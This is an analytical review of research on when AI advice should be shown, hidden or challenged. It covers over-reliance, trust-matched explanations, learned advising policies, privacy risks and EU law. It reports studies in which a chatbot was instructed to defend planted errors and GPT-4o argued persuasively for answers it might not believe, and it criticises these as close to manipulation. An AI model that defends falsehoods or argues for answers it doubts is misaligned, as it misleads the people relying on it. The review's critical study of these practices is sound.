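In a test with 30 people, the original rules predicted 77.5% of each person's next decisions and the corrected rules predicted 80.7%. The difference was not significant, so the third step may not be worth the trouble. A person's average estimate correlated at 0.48 with their actual accuracy. When only one of the two, the person or the AI, was right, the method identified which one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that used only the AI's confidence.

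The main experiment had 289 participants without special expertise, whom the researchers divided into five groups for another 20 cases.

| Group | What people saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case only | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's advice and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The advice and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The advice at once if the AI's estimate was higher; otherwise only after answering first | 76.7% |
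| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation every time, but the advice only if the AI's estimate was higher | 75.4% |

Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. The other two methods had similar scores but missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.078 for both). When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it significantly less often under the adaptive workflow and the adaptive recommendation than when they saw its confidence.

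Hiding the advice had drawbacks. When the AI had low confidence but was right, people in the adaptive recommendation group did significantly worse than those who saw the AI's confidence. They also agreed with the AI less even when the system showed its answer, and seemed to become sceptical of it in general, perhaps because they so often received no advice. The direct display always showed the advice, but 23% of its users doubted the estimate of their own ability and 25% ignored the numbers.

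The experiment does not show that estimating people's skill caused the improvement. It had no group that always answered first, and no group in which the system chose the order at random or from the AI's confidence alone. The adaptive workflow might have worked because it made people answer first more often.

The method would also be hard to apply to a chatbot. It needs 20 unaided answers on one narrow task and a way to measure how similar two cases are. Both are possible when the task is predicting income from five facts, but not for most questions people ask an LLM.

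### Learning when advice helps

A system can also use other people's decisions to learn when its advice is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked people to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. The AI, a risk-assessment algorithm, gave its own estimate from 0% to 100%.

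A second model was trained on 6,250 estimates by 250 people from an earlier study. Each example contained the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate, the person's estimate and a label showing which estimate was closer to the truth. In the new experiment, a person first made an estimate alone. The system then showed the algorithm's estimate only if the second model predicted that it would be closer than the person's. The system therefore infers what someone knows about a case from their first answer, without a quiz or personal history.

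In the experiment, 1,096 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each judged 50 defendants. One group never saw advice, and another saw it after every first answer. A third saw it at random, about as often as the learned rule would have shown it. An "omniscient" group saw it exactly when it was closer to the truth than the worker's first answer, which only the researchers could know.

The table gives a linear score, which is 1 minus the error, and a quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared error. If a person estimates a 30% risk and the defendant complies with the terms of release, the error is 0.3, so the scores are 0.7 and 0.91.

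| | Right choice about whether to show advice | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Random advice | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Advice every time | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| Learned rule | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Omniscient rule | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The learned rule was significantly better than giving advice every time or at random. This is stronger evidence for targeting than Ma and colleagues' experiment, because the random group shows that giving less advice was not enough by itself.

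The practical gain is less impressive. The paper's figures imply that between 30% and 33% of the defendants violated their terms. Answering 0% for every defendant would therefore have given a linear score of about 0.67 to 0.70, higher than that of any group in the table. The linear score rewards extreme guesses, so the quadratic score is a better guide. Answering 30% for everyone would have given a quadratic score of about 0.78 to 0.79, roughly the same as the group with the learned rule, while the algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

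The rule also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people who saw advice every time wrongly rated 38% of compliant defendants as high risk, compared with 23% under the learned rule. But they wrongly rated 42% of violators as low risk, compared with 51% under the learned rule. Which approach is better depends on how harmful it is to detain someone who would have complied, relative to releasing someone who does not.

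Rarer advice had more influence. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, people who saw advice every time adopted it exactly in about 31% of cases, compared with 74% for people under the learned rule. Within the random group, people who happened to see less advice also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. The effect is useful when the advice is good, but a selective system sometimes shows advice that doesn't improve on the person's own estimate. By a rough calculation from their figures, the learned rule showed advice in 37 of every 100 cases, and in about 13 of those 37 the person's own estimate was at least as good. In such cases, scarcity may make people more likely to follow advice they should ignore.

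### Fitting abstention to one expert

Wolczynski and colleagues fit the AI to an individual expert. Their system uses records of how accurate she is on different kinds of cases, how confident she is, and how often she accepts advice that contradicts her. It gives advice only when the expected improvement is worth the time she will spend resolving the disagreement.

If both kinds of wrong decision are equally harmful, their rule for a conflict case comes down to giving advice when

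a × (1 − 2q) > c

where a is the chance that the expert accepts the advice, q is the chance that the advice is wrong, and c is the cost of the disagreement as a share of the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose that the AI is right in 70% of conflict cases and c is 0.1. For an expert who accepts half of the advice, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the system should speak up. For one who accepts a fifth of it, the left side is 0.08, and the system should stay silent.

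The researchers tested the idea with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. Once they penalized disagreements, an ordinary AI that advised on every case often did more harm than good, even when it was more accurate than the expert. In one heart disease simulation, the expert was right 83% of the time and the AI 78%. Advice from this AI on every case made the results worse even without a penalty for disagreements, but the selective version could still improve them by concentrating on cases where the expert was weak.

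In another simulation, an overconfident doctor diagnosed men with 90% accuracy and women with 60% accuracy, but was 97.5% confident about both. Most of the patients were men, but 65% of the fitted system's advice that contradicted the doctor was about women. The system also learned to give advice with higher confidence, because this doctor would ignore less confident advice. For female patients, the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept the fitted system's advice as the ordinary AI's.

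The experts were all simulated, and they followed the same kind of acceptance model that the system assumed, which gives the method an advantage it might not have in a hospital. The system's benefit shrank when the researchers added errors to its estimate of how an expert responds to advice. A real doctor might also change her behaviour over time or take the AI's silence as agreement. The system needs a trial period with each expert before it can start, which is probably practical only where the same person makes many similar decisions.

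### Experts who reject good advice and novices who need practice

A rule that adds friction for people who outperform the model can harm experts who already listen to it too little. If a doctor is right 90% of the time and rejects nearly all contrary advice, reminding her of her skill gives her another reason to reject it, even when she is wrong. Under the rule by Wolczynski and colleagues, the system may instead stop advising her, because advice she won't accept isn't worth her time. This saves effort but leaves her mistakes uncorrected. It would be better to find the kinds of case she gets wrong and present strong evidence there, as the system did for the female patients in the simulation.

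Novices usually do worse than the model, so the rule gives them immediate access to its answers. This makes sense if the aim is to get the current question right, but novices also have the most to learn from trying the question themselves. Collins and colleagues mention students' learning as a reason for friction, yet their rule adds friction only for people who already do well on a topic.

Suppose a novice gets 50% of questions right alone and 80% by following the model. If she does 100 questions alone, she gets 30 fewer right than she would with the model. If the practice raises her unaided accuracy by 10 percentage points, she makes up the difference after another 300 questions without AI. The practice is easily worthwhile for a student who will face an exam and years of work on her own. It makes less sense for someone with a single question about her tax return, or for someone who will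 always have access to the model, unless practice also helps her notice its mistakes.

A designer who wants people to learn should therefore target those who would gain most from practice, and these may not be the people who currently outperform the model. One option is to make novices answer before they see the advice. Ma and colleagues' adaptive workflow does this only for people it estimates to be stronger than the AI on a case, so a tutoring system might need to reverse that rule.

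There is little direct evidence on learning. Noti and Chen looked at whether people's first estimates improved over the 50 cases. Under the learned and omniscient rules, people's first estimates were increasingly often at least as close to the truth as the algorithm's, while the other groups showed no such trend. As a result, the learned rule gave people less advice over time. Noti and Chen compare this to training wheels. But the accuracy of the first estimates improved only weakly.

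The clearest finding is that constant advice made people imitate the algorithm. People without advice estimated the risk at 0% in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never gave 0%, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped giving 0% too. People under the learned rule still gave it in 11.0% of cases. Selective advice may therefore help people keep knowledge that the AI lacks, though a session without AI some weeks later would better test what they had learned.

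## Targeting by the person's trust and habits of reliance

Equally skilled people can respond differently when an AI disagrees with them. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 74% of cases correctly without help, but one nearly always switches to the AI's diagnosis when it differs from hers, and the other almost never does. A rule based on skill treats them alike, even though the first needs something to slow her down and the second needs a reason to take the advice seriously. Either doctor may need different treatment a few hours later, such as after the AI has misled her or when she is in a hurry.

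In the cost-benefit rule, these differences affect F(wrong) and F(right), which measure how much an intervention reduces acceptance of wrong and right advice. A warning can't prevent a mistake that the person wouldn't have made anyway. Suppose the AI is wrong in 40% of conflict cases and a warning halves the acceptance of wrong advice. Per 100 conflict cases, warnings then prevent 5.2 mistakes for a person who accepts 26% of wrong advice, but only 1.6 for a person who accepts 8%. If an interruption does a fiftieth as much harm as a mistake, 100 warnings do as much harm as two mistakes, so only the first person should get them, and only if they don't make her reject much good advice.

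### Explanations matched to trust

The rates of 26% and 8% come from doctors in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Participants each solved 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice and its confidence. After each problem, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI's help from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem.

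Without AI help, laypeople with a degree got 67% of school science questions right, choosing between two answers, and doctors got 74% of diagnoses right, choosing from four for each invented patient. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time in its calibrated version and 64% in its overconfident version, which the researchers used only for the science questions.

In conflict cases, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures come from only 20 doctors, who saw roughly 170 wrong diagnoses between them. The figures also pool all the doctors' decisions, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors rather than changes in each doctor's trust. This affects design because a system could measure a stable level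 of trust once but would have to keep tracking one that changes.

In the main experiments, groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors each used one version of the system. One version added a supporting explanation when a participant's last rating was 4 or lower. GPT-4o wrote three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer, and the participant had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. Another version added a counter-explanation when the rating was 9 or 10. The AI kept its answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

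The table compares these versions to having no intervention, in conflict cases at the relevant level of trust. The ranges cover the two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task. Total inappropriate reliance is the under-reliance rate plus the over-reliance rate.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in under-reliance | 13–31% | – |
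| Fall in over-reliance | – | 10–23% |
| Fall in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Gain in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

According to the paper's abstract, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% and accuracy rose by 20%. The 38% fall came from supporting explanations at low trust and the 20% rise from counter-explanations at high trust, so no single intervention achieved both. The text does not specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The improvements were smaller across all conflict cases because most of those cases got no intervention.

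Srinivasan and Thomason also compared targeting each kind of explanation with showing it all the time. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and on science questions with the calibrated AI, they increased under-reliance at low trust. The researchers suspect that people saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than targeted ones, and with the overconfident AI, people at high trust did worse with them than with no intervention.

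This is good evidence for showing explanations sparingly, but weaker evidence for using trust to decide when. No group saw the same number of explanations at random moments, so rarity alone might explain part of the benefit. A supporting explanation can also raise someone's trust, which removes their later decisions from the low-trust set. The low-trust decisions that remain may therefore differ from those in the group without explanations. The sets were also small, and in most conditions fewer than ten people made enough decisions at very high or very low trust to calculate individual rates of under-reliance or over-reliance.

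Another experiment combined the two interventions in one session, showing participants supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. The combination gave the highest overall accuracy on both tasks with the calibrated AI, and the interventions did not seem to interfere with each other.

Pauses helped only when trust was high. On the science questions, making people wait 10 seconds after they saw the advice improved accuracy and reduced inappropriate reliance. When trust was low, delaying the advice by 10 seconds with a message that the AI was thinking did not help. No group had to pause every time, so the experiment cannot show that targeted pauses work better than constant ones.

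The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM, and gave science questions to two groups of 30 participants. They ran the model ten times on each question, with reasoning each time, and derived the advice and its confidence from the answers. When a participant's trust was low, the system also showed the reasoning from a run that agreed with the advice, and when trust was high, it showed the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer.

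| | No intervention | Matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These results point in the same direction as the earlier experiments, but the researchers did not test an always-on version with the LLM. The method also has a limitation when the LLM is confidently wrong, because if all ten runs reach the same wrong answer, none of them produces reasoning for the other answer that could be shown to a trusting user.

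### Asking about trust or inferring it

All of these interventions depended on people rating their trust after every problem. Giving ratings seemed to have little effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer. On the science task, people who gave ratings switched in 48.6% of conflict cases, compared with 49.9% for people who did not. But few chatbot users would rate every answer, and users seldom learn immediately whether an answer was correct.

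People's opinions of an AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, though the label did not change how much they relied on it. In the science and diagnosis tasks, trust ratings correlated strongly with the switch rate (0.80 to 0.95), but the researchers calculated these correlations from the average switch rate at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so a trust rating predicts any one decision much less well than it predicts the average.

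Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the history of a session. They tuned five methods on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30. One of the simpler methods updates its estimate after each problem:

new estimate = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old estimate

If r is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0, three right answers raise it to 0.49, and a mistake then lowers it to 0.19. The estimates correlated at 0.43 with the trust people reported.

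The researchers scored how well the five methods detected high and low trust using F1, which combines the share of such moments a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and no method scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. A method that scores 0.5 might miss half the moments of high trust and be wrong about half the moments it flags. Four of the methods also require information about whether the AI's answers were right, which a chatbot usually doesn't have.

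### How stable a person's reliance is

A designer could instead measure how often someone has accepted wrong advice before. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this rate is stable. Online participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens by following rules on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers counted any agreement with an inferior or wrong recommendation as over-reliance, even if the participant would have chosen the same medicine without the AI.

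In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. Over-reliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them among people who saw the advice immediately, and 36% without timers and 44% with them among people who answered before seeing it. For people with immediate advice, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. A person who checks advice carefully in the morning might therefore accept it more readily under an afternoon deadline.

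People nevertheless differed fairly consistently. The researchers labelled the half of participants with the highest rates of over-reliance "overreliers". A person's label in the first ten minutes predicted their label in the last ten, both with and without timers. The researchers report only test statistics, but these imply that the two labels matched for about two-thirds of people, whereas guessing would match half. A system that relied on the first label would therefore misclassify about one person in three.

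In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without a timer. Their behaviour was also stable, except that when people began without a timer, their behaviour in that first period did not predict the rest of the session. A rate measured without time pressure may therefore be a poor guide to what someone does under pressure.

Swaroop and colleagues measured five broad personality traits, need for cognition and how well people thought they performed under pressure, and none of these significantly predicted over-reliance. The printed statistics are puzzling, however, because one reported correlation of −0.28 has a p-value of 0.07, while a correlation of that size among about 138 people would normally have a p-value near 0.001. The questionnaires were also very short, so the study does not rule out a link with personality.

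The researchers also explored how a system might use the over-reliance rate. Under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with immediate advice and 70% when they answered first. The other participants did about equally well either way, but were faster with immediate advice. This suggests making only overreliers answer first, and only on hard questions. However, the researchers compared these subgroups after the experiment and did not test the resulting rule.

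They pursued the idea in a later paper, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). According to Srinivasan and Thomason, it uses probe questions to estimate how likely a user is to over-rely later. A shortcut like this is necessary because a system can observe over-reliance only when its advice is wrong. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, 100 answers provide about ten observations. Someone who accepts half of all wrong advice on average could easily accept anywhere from three to seven of those ten. Measuring the habit takes even longer with a better AI, because it makes mistakes less often.

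### Signs of over-reliance in a chat

A chatbot can observe how someone uses its answers without knowing whether they are right. To find out whether such behaviour reveals over-reliance, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people from two universities as they used a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

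- Ranking: they ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, with and without the chatbot, which gave a wrong ranking.
- Summary: they summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot introduced 11 factual errors.
- Trip: they planned a visit to Copenhagen, and the chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking, it was based on how much worse she did with the chatbot than without it.

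A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to compress each window into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar windows. Of the 154 groups, 54 had a consistent relationship with over-reliance scores, and in 18 of those 54 the scores were significantly high or low. The researchers then examined typical windows and described five patterns.

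| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Pattern absent | Scrolling and pausing on the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot's answer | Ranking | Looking back at it for each item | Reading it once, then ranking the items alone |
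| Editing | Summary | Rapid scrolling and moving large blocks of text | Placing the cursor precisely and changing details |
| Hesitating before a question | Ranking | A long pause, then typing and deleting text in the chat | Pattern absent |

In the last and least expected pattern, nine people seemed to doubt the chatbot and questioned it, for example by pointing out that there is no air on the moon, but ended up accepting its answers. One participant said the chatbot had been convincing. A rule that treats follow-up questions as a sign of careful checking would miss these people. But the pattern may depend on the chatbot's refusal to back down, since another model might correct itself when asked the same questions.

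The study is still some way from a detector that works during a conversation. It gave every window the person's score for the whole task, so the data don't show when she accepted a false statement. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task. The link with copying is also partly built into the scoring, because someone who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors into her answer without editing it will keep all three.

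Behaviour such as pasting a chatbot's text can indicate that someone is relying heavily on the model, but it looks much the same whether the text is correct or false. The system therefore needs a separate estimate of whether the model is wrong.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data for a predictive model, and that the time limit, low motivation or ignorance of LLM errors could produce the same behaviour. They propose using the patterns to trigger mild measures. For example, if someone pastes repeatedly, the system could highlight names and numbers for her to check. A false alarm would barely inconvenience her, so this seems a sensible use of weak evidence, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

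### Learning which help works for each person

A system can also learn which kind of help works for each person from that person's results, without measuring trust. The results reflect both skill and reliance. Someone who ignores advice will do about equally well with and without it, and someone who accepts bad advice will do worse with it on topics where the AI is weak.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a system called Modiste that does this with a contextual bandit. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who tries several slot machines to find out which pays best. In a contextual bandit, the best choice also depends on the situation. Modiste repeats four steps:

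1. It receives a question, which is the context (the state, in the terms of reinforcement learning).
2. For each available form of help, it finds similar questions that the person has already answered with that help, and calculates how often she was wrong.
3. It chooses the form with the lowest estimated error rate, with an adjustment that favours forms it has tried less often. This choice is the action.
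4. It checks her answer and updates the estimate. The reward is 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Suppose a person has got four out of five maths questions right alone and three out of five when shown the model's answer. Modiste would normally hide the model's answer on the next similar question, but would show it if she had got only two right alone.

The researchers tested Modiste with 80 online participants in the USA. In one task, 30 people identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a classifier's prediction or with labels from other people. People made significantly fewer errors with the better version of Modiste than with any fixed form of help. But the researchers had degraded the images so that different forms of help worked for different animals, and only five people used each version.

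The other 50 participants answered 60 exam questions on the same four topics as in the friction experiment by Collins and colleagues, with the same 2022 language model. Modiste could show or hide the model's answer. People did better with Modiste than without any AI, but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer. Most people benefited from the model on nearly everything, so there was little to gain from hiding its answers. Still, Modiste learned to hide them on maths questions for some people who were good at maths. The scores came from each person's last ten questions, about 100 answers per version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

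Modiste chooses help for one question at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can also account for how that help affects later decisions. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a decision aid for prescribing exercise. The system learned offline, meaning from existing records instead of by experimenting on its users. The records came from 142 people who received randomly chosen kinds of help.

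The state included the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. The action was one of four kinds of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice on request. For one set of policies the reward was a correct decision. For another it was correct answers to test questions afterwards, which measured learning. A third set combined the two. The researchers used a method called Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state:

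Q(state, action) = average of [reward now + γ × the highest Q available in the next state]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Once the system has estimated these values, it chooses the action with the highest Q.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, compared the learned policies with other kinds of support. Policies trained for accuracy produced significantly more correct decisions in both. Learning was harder to improve, and the policy trained for it beat the accuracy policy only among people low in need for cognition in the first experiment. The paper attributes this partly to a weak signal, since learning was tested after the decisions, while each decision had its own score. It also suggests that perhaps none of the four kinds of help reliably improved learning.

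The learned policies also showed that people low in need for cognition rarely ask for advice when it is available on request. For them, a request button is therefore close to having no AI, and it may reduce over-reliance mainly because they see little advice, good or bad.

### When the intervention changes the habit

Srinivasan and Thomason object that Modiste assumes a person will keep responding to each form of help in the same way. Suppose it learns that someone does well with the model's advice on biology. If the model's advice then misleads her several times on computer science, she may start ignoring it on biology too, and the earlier records will be out of date. A system could give recent answers more weight, but it would have fewer answers to learn from.

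Offline reinforcement learning can represent such changes if the state includes something that tracks them, such as the AI's recent mistakes. But it learns from records of people who experienced a different policy. In the alien experiment, people without timers over-relied more on immediate advice when they received it on only some puzzles, much as Noti and Chen had found with rarer advice. An exploratory analysis in the later paper by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that the help people saw before affects which strategies they learn. A policy trained on people who got random help may therefore be wrong about how people behave when they get the help it selects.

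Rules based on trust can create a loop as well. A trusting user sees counter-explanations, and her trust falls below the threshold, so they stop. The AI then gives several right answers, her trust rises, and the counter-explanations return. She may reasonably assume that they appear when the AI is unsure of an answer, but they depend only on her trust.

If the AI is far more accurate than the user, a trust rating as high as 9 may be sensible, and lowering it could cause more mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason accept this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's reliability. That would make the rule safer, but it again requires estimating how often the AI is wrong, which is difficult.

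### Privacy and manipulation

A system that detects when someone is easily persuaded can be used to exploit that person. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could use a model of users' trust to mislead or manipulate them, and they recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

The study's own interventions show how close help can be to manipulation. Supporting explanations make distrustful people accept more advice. GPT-4o wrote these explanations and was instructed to argue convincingly for an option even if it did not believe the option was right. A company that wanted more people to follow its AI could use the supporting explanations and leave out the counter-explanations. The message that the AI was thinking was also untrue, since no extra reasoning took place. It didn't work in the experiment, but a designer should have rejected it even if it had.

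Inferring trust from behaviour also requires monitoring. The browser extension in the chat study recorded mouse movements, typing activity, the length of copied text and switches to other windows. Participants agreed to this for 90 minutes of research. A commercial product that did the same every day would build a detailed record of how someone works, and a list of people who accept claims without checking would be valuable to advertisers and fraudsters. An employer might use trust scores to judge staff, even though the label in the alien experiment would misclassify about one person in three.

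Some of the benefit may be possible without a hidden profile. A user could choose to answer difficult questions herself first, or rate her trust occasionally when the stakes justify the interruption. If a system does estimate her over-reliance, it could keep the estimate on her device and delete it after the session. Telling users that high trust ratings bring counter-explanations might reduce the effect, because they may report lower trust to avoid them, but it would at least give them that choice.

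## Targeting by stakes, role and organisational rules

An organisation can decide when to intervene without profiling anyone. A hospital might require a second signature on every chemotherapy dose that an AI helped to calculate, whoever the doctor is and however confident the AI was. Such rules depend only on the setting of a decision, which includes how much harm a mistake could do, the person's job, the time available and the law. The organisation usually knows these in advance, so it can write the rule into policy as well as software.

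### What a mistake would cost

In the earlier example of the cost-benefit rule, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice were equally harmful, and the intervention was worthwhile once the chance of wrong advice exceeded 40%. That threshold drops to about 6% if only accepting wrong advice becomes ten times as harmful, but to 34% if both errors do. A policy that adds friction to all high-stakes work does not distinguish between these cases.

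It also matters whether anyone can undo the mistake. If a supervising lawyer catches four out of five errors in a junior's memo before they do any damage, the expected harm from accepting wrong advice falls by 80%, and there is much less reason to interrupt the junior. This assumes that the supervisor checks the memo herself rather than trusting that the junior has.

### Accountability, role and time pressure

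A company may display a warning to limit its liability, even if the warning changes nobody's behaviour. Bhatt and Sargeant describe a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The jury did not blame the driver-assistance system, because Tesla had told drivers to keep full control of the car. An organisation that uses a disclaimer should therefore check whether it reduces mistakes or only shifts the blame for them.

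Rules based on role are easy to enforce because software can identify a user's job from their login. The law sometimes sets such rules. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI may still give advice.

La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, propose that friction could also vary with a person's authority. They argue that friction that helps one person working with one AI may be useless or harmful where many people and machines have to coordinate, as in disaster response. For example, a 30-second delay might not matter to an official planning next month's supplies but could endanger a crew deciding whether to evacuate a street. The paper offers design principles but no experiment, partly because data from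 real applications are lacking.

Employers also control many deadlines, and time pressure raised over-reliance in the alien experiment. A law firm knows when a court filing is due, so it doesn't have to infer from typing patterns that a lawyer is in a hurry. It could require a second reader for anything an AI helped to draft in the last few hours before filing, or set an earlier internal deadline, which might make that check unnecessary.

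### A law firm's rule for client advice

Bhatt and Sargeant suggest that a law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealings with clients. Another rule would let paralegals use it for routine tasks but keep it out of attorneys' advisory work. The following example of the first rule is invented.

The firm's partners set the rule because they are responsible for the firm's work and know its professional duties. They reason that a senior lawyer will review a research memo, whereas a client may act on advice immediately. They consider a ban and a mild friction that has the same effects as the intervention in the earlier worked example. Without either measure, lawyers would accept 60% of wrong advice and 75% of right advice. Accepting wrong advice causes a loss of 1 in research and 10 in client work, and rejecting right advice causes a loss of 1 in both. Each use of either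 measure adds a loss of 0.02.

| Net benefit per 1,000 conflict cases | Mild friction | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Research, AI wrong in 15% of cases | −75 | −567.5 |
| Client advice, AI wrong in 15% of cases | +195 | +242.5 |
| Client advice, AI wrong in 10% of cases | +90 | −95 |

On these figures, the partners are right to leave research alone and ban AI from client advice, but only with the weaker model. With a model that is wrong in only 10% of conflict cases, the ban does more harm than good, while friction is still worthwhile. The partners would therefore have to review the policy whenever the model changes.

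To enforce the rule, the firm's chatbot asks for a case number and a purpose before each session. The chat opens normally if a lawyer selects "research", but selecting "client advice" sends her to the firm's library of past letters instead. A filter also blocks requests to draft something for a client. Bhatt and Sargeant mention a softer option, in which the model refuses queries that border on legal advice but still gives general legal information.

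Suppose an associate has to send a letter by six o'clock. She selects "research", asks how a tenant can end a commercial lease early, and pastes most of the answer into her letter. The filter allows the request because it looks like ordinary research. She has relabelled the task, but she may not feel she has broken a rule, because she did need to research the question. If the filter had blocked her, she could have asked another chatbot on her phone. The firm would then have no record of the exchange, and she might have disclosed confidential client information.

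Bhatt and Sargeant warn that employees' motives may differ from those of an organisation's owners. An associate with a heavy workload benefits from the time she saves, while the firm bears much of the risk. Evasion can remove a ban's advantage over friction. With the weaker model, this happens if staff get round the ban in a fifth of cases.

The firm could instead have a second lawyer open every cited case just before a letter goes out, whether or not the author admits to using AI. Lawyers could not avoid this check by relabelling the task, and it would also catch mistakes from outside chatbots. However, it would take more time because it would cover letters that lawyers wrote without AI.

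California's new rules prohibit lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. Law firms still have to decide how much AI help is acceptable short of that.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mentions over-reliance only in its rules for "high-risk" systems. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that a system's classification depends largely on its purpose and how an organisation uses it. The law firm's research chatbot would probably not be high-risk, but the same LLM could be if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

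Article 14 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so designers have a legal reason to vary their measures with the setting.

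The awareness requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weak, because people can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. The article sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and no method for measuring it. Designers must choose between warnings, friction and other measures themselves.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This intervention is selective, targeted by type of decision. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

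According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise the work as they like. The IAPP warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also softened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Organisations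 must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Decisions made solely by machines

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent, but she can still ask for human intervention and contest those decisions. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

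Adding an employee who clicks "approve" does not necessarily satisfy the rule. Bhatt and Sargeant explain that a decision still counts as solely automated if the person cannot influence the outcome. Designers therefore have to give reviewers real power to change decisions, but the article doesn't cover how to make sure reviewers use it. A reviewer who agrees with the AI 99% of the time may be carefully checking an excellent system or approving its outputs without reading them.

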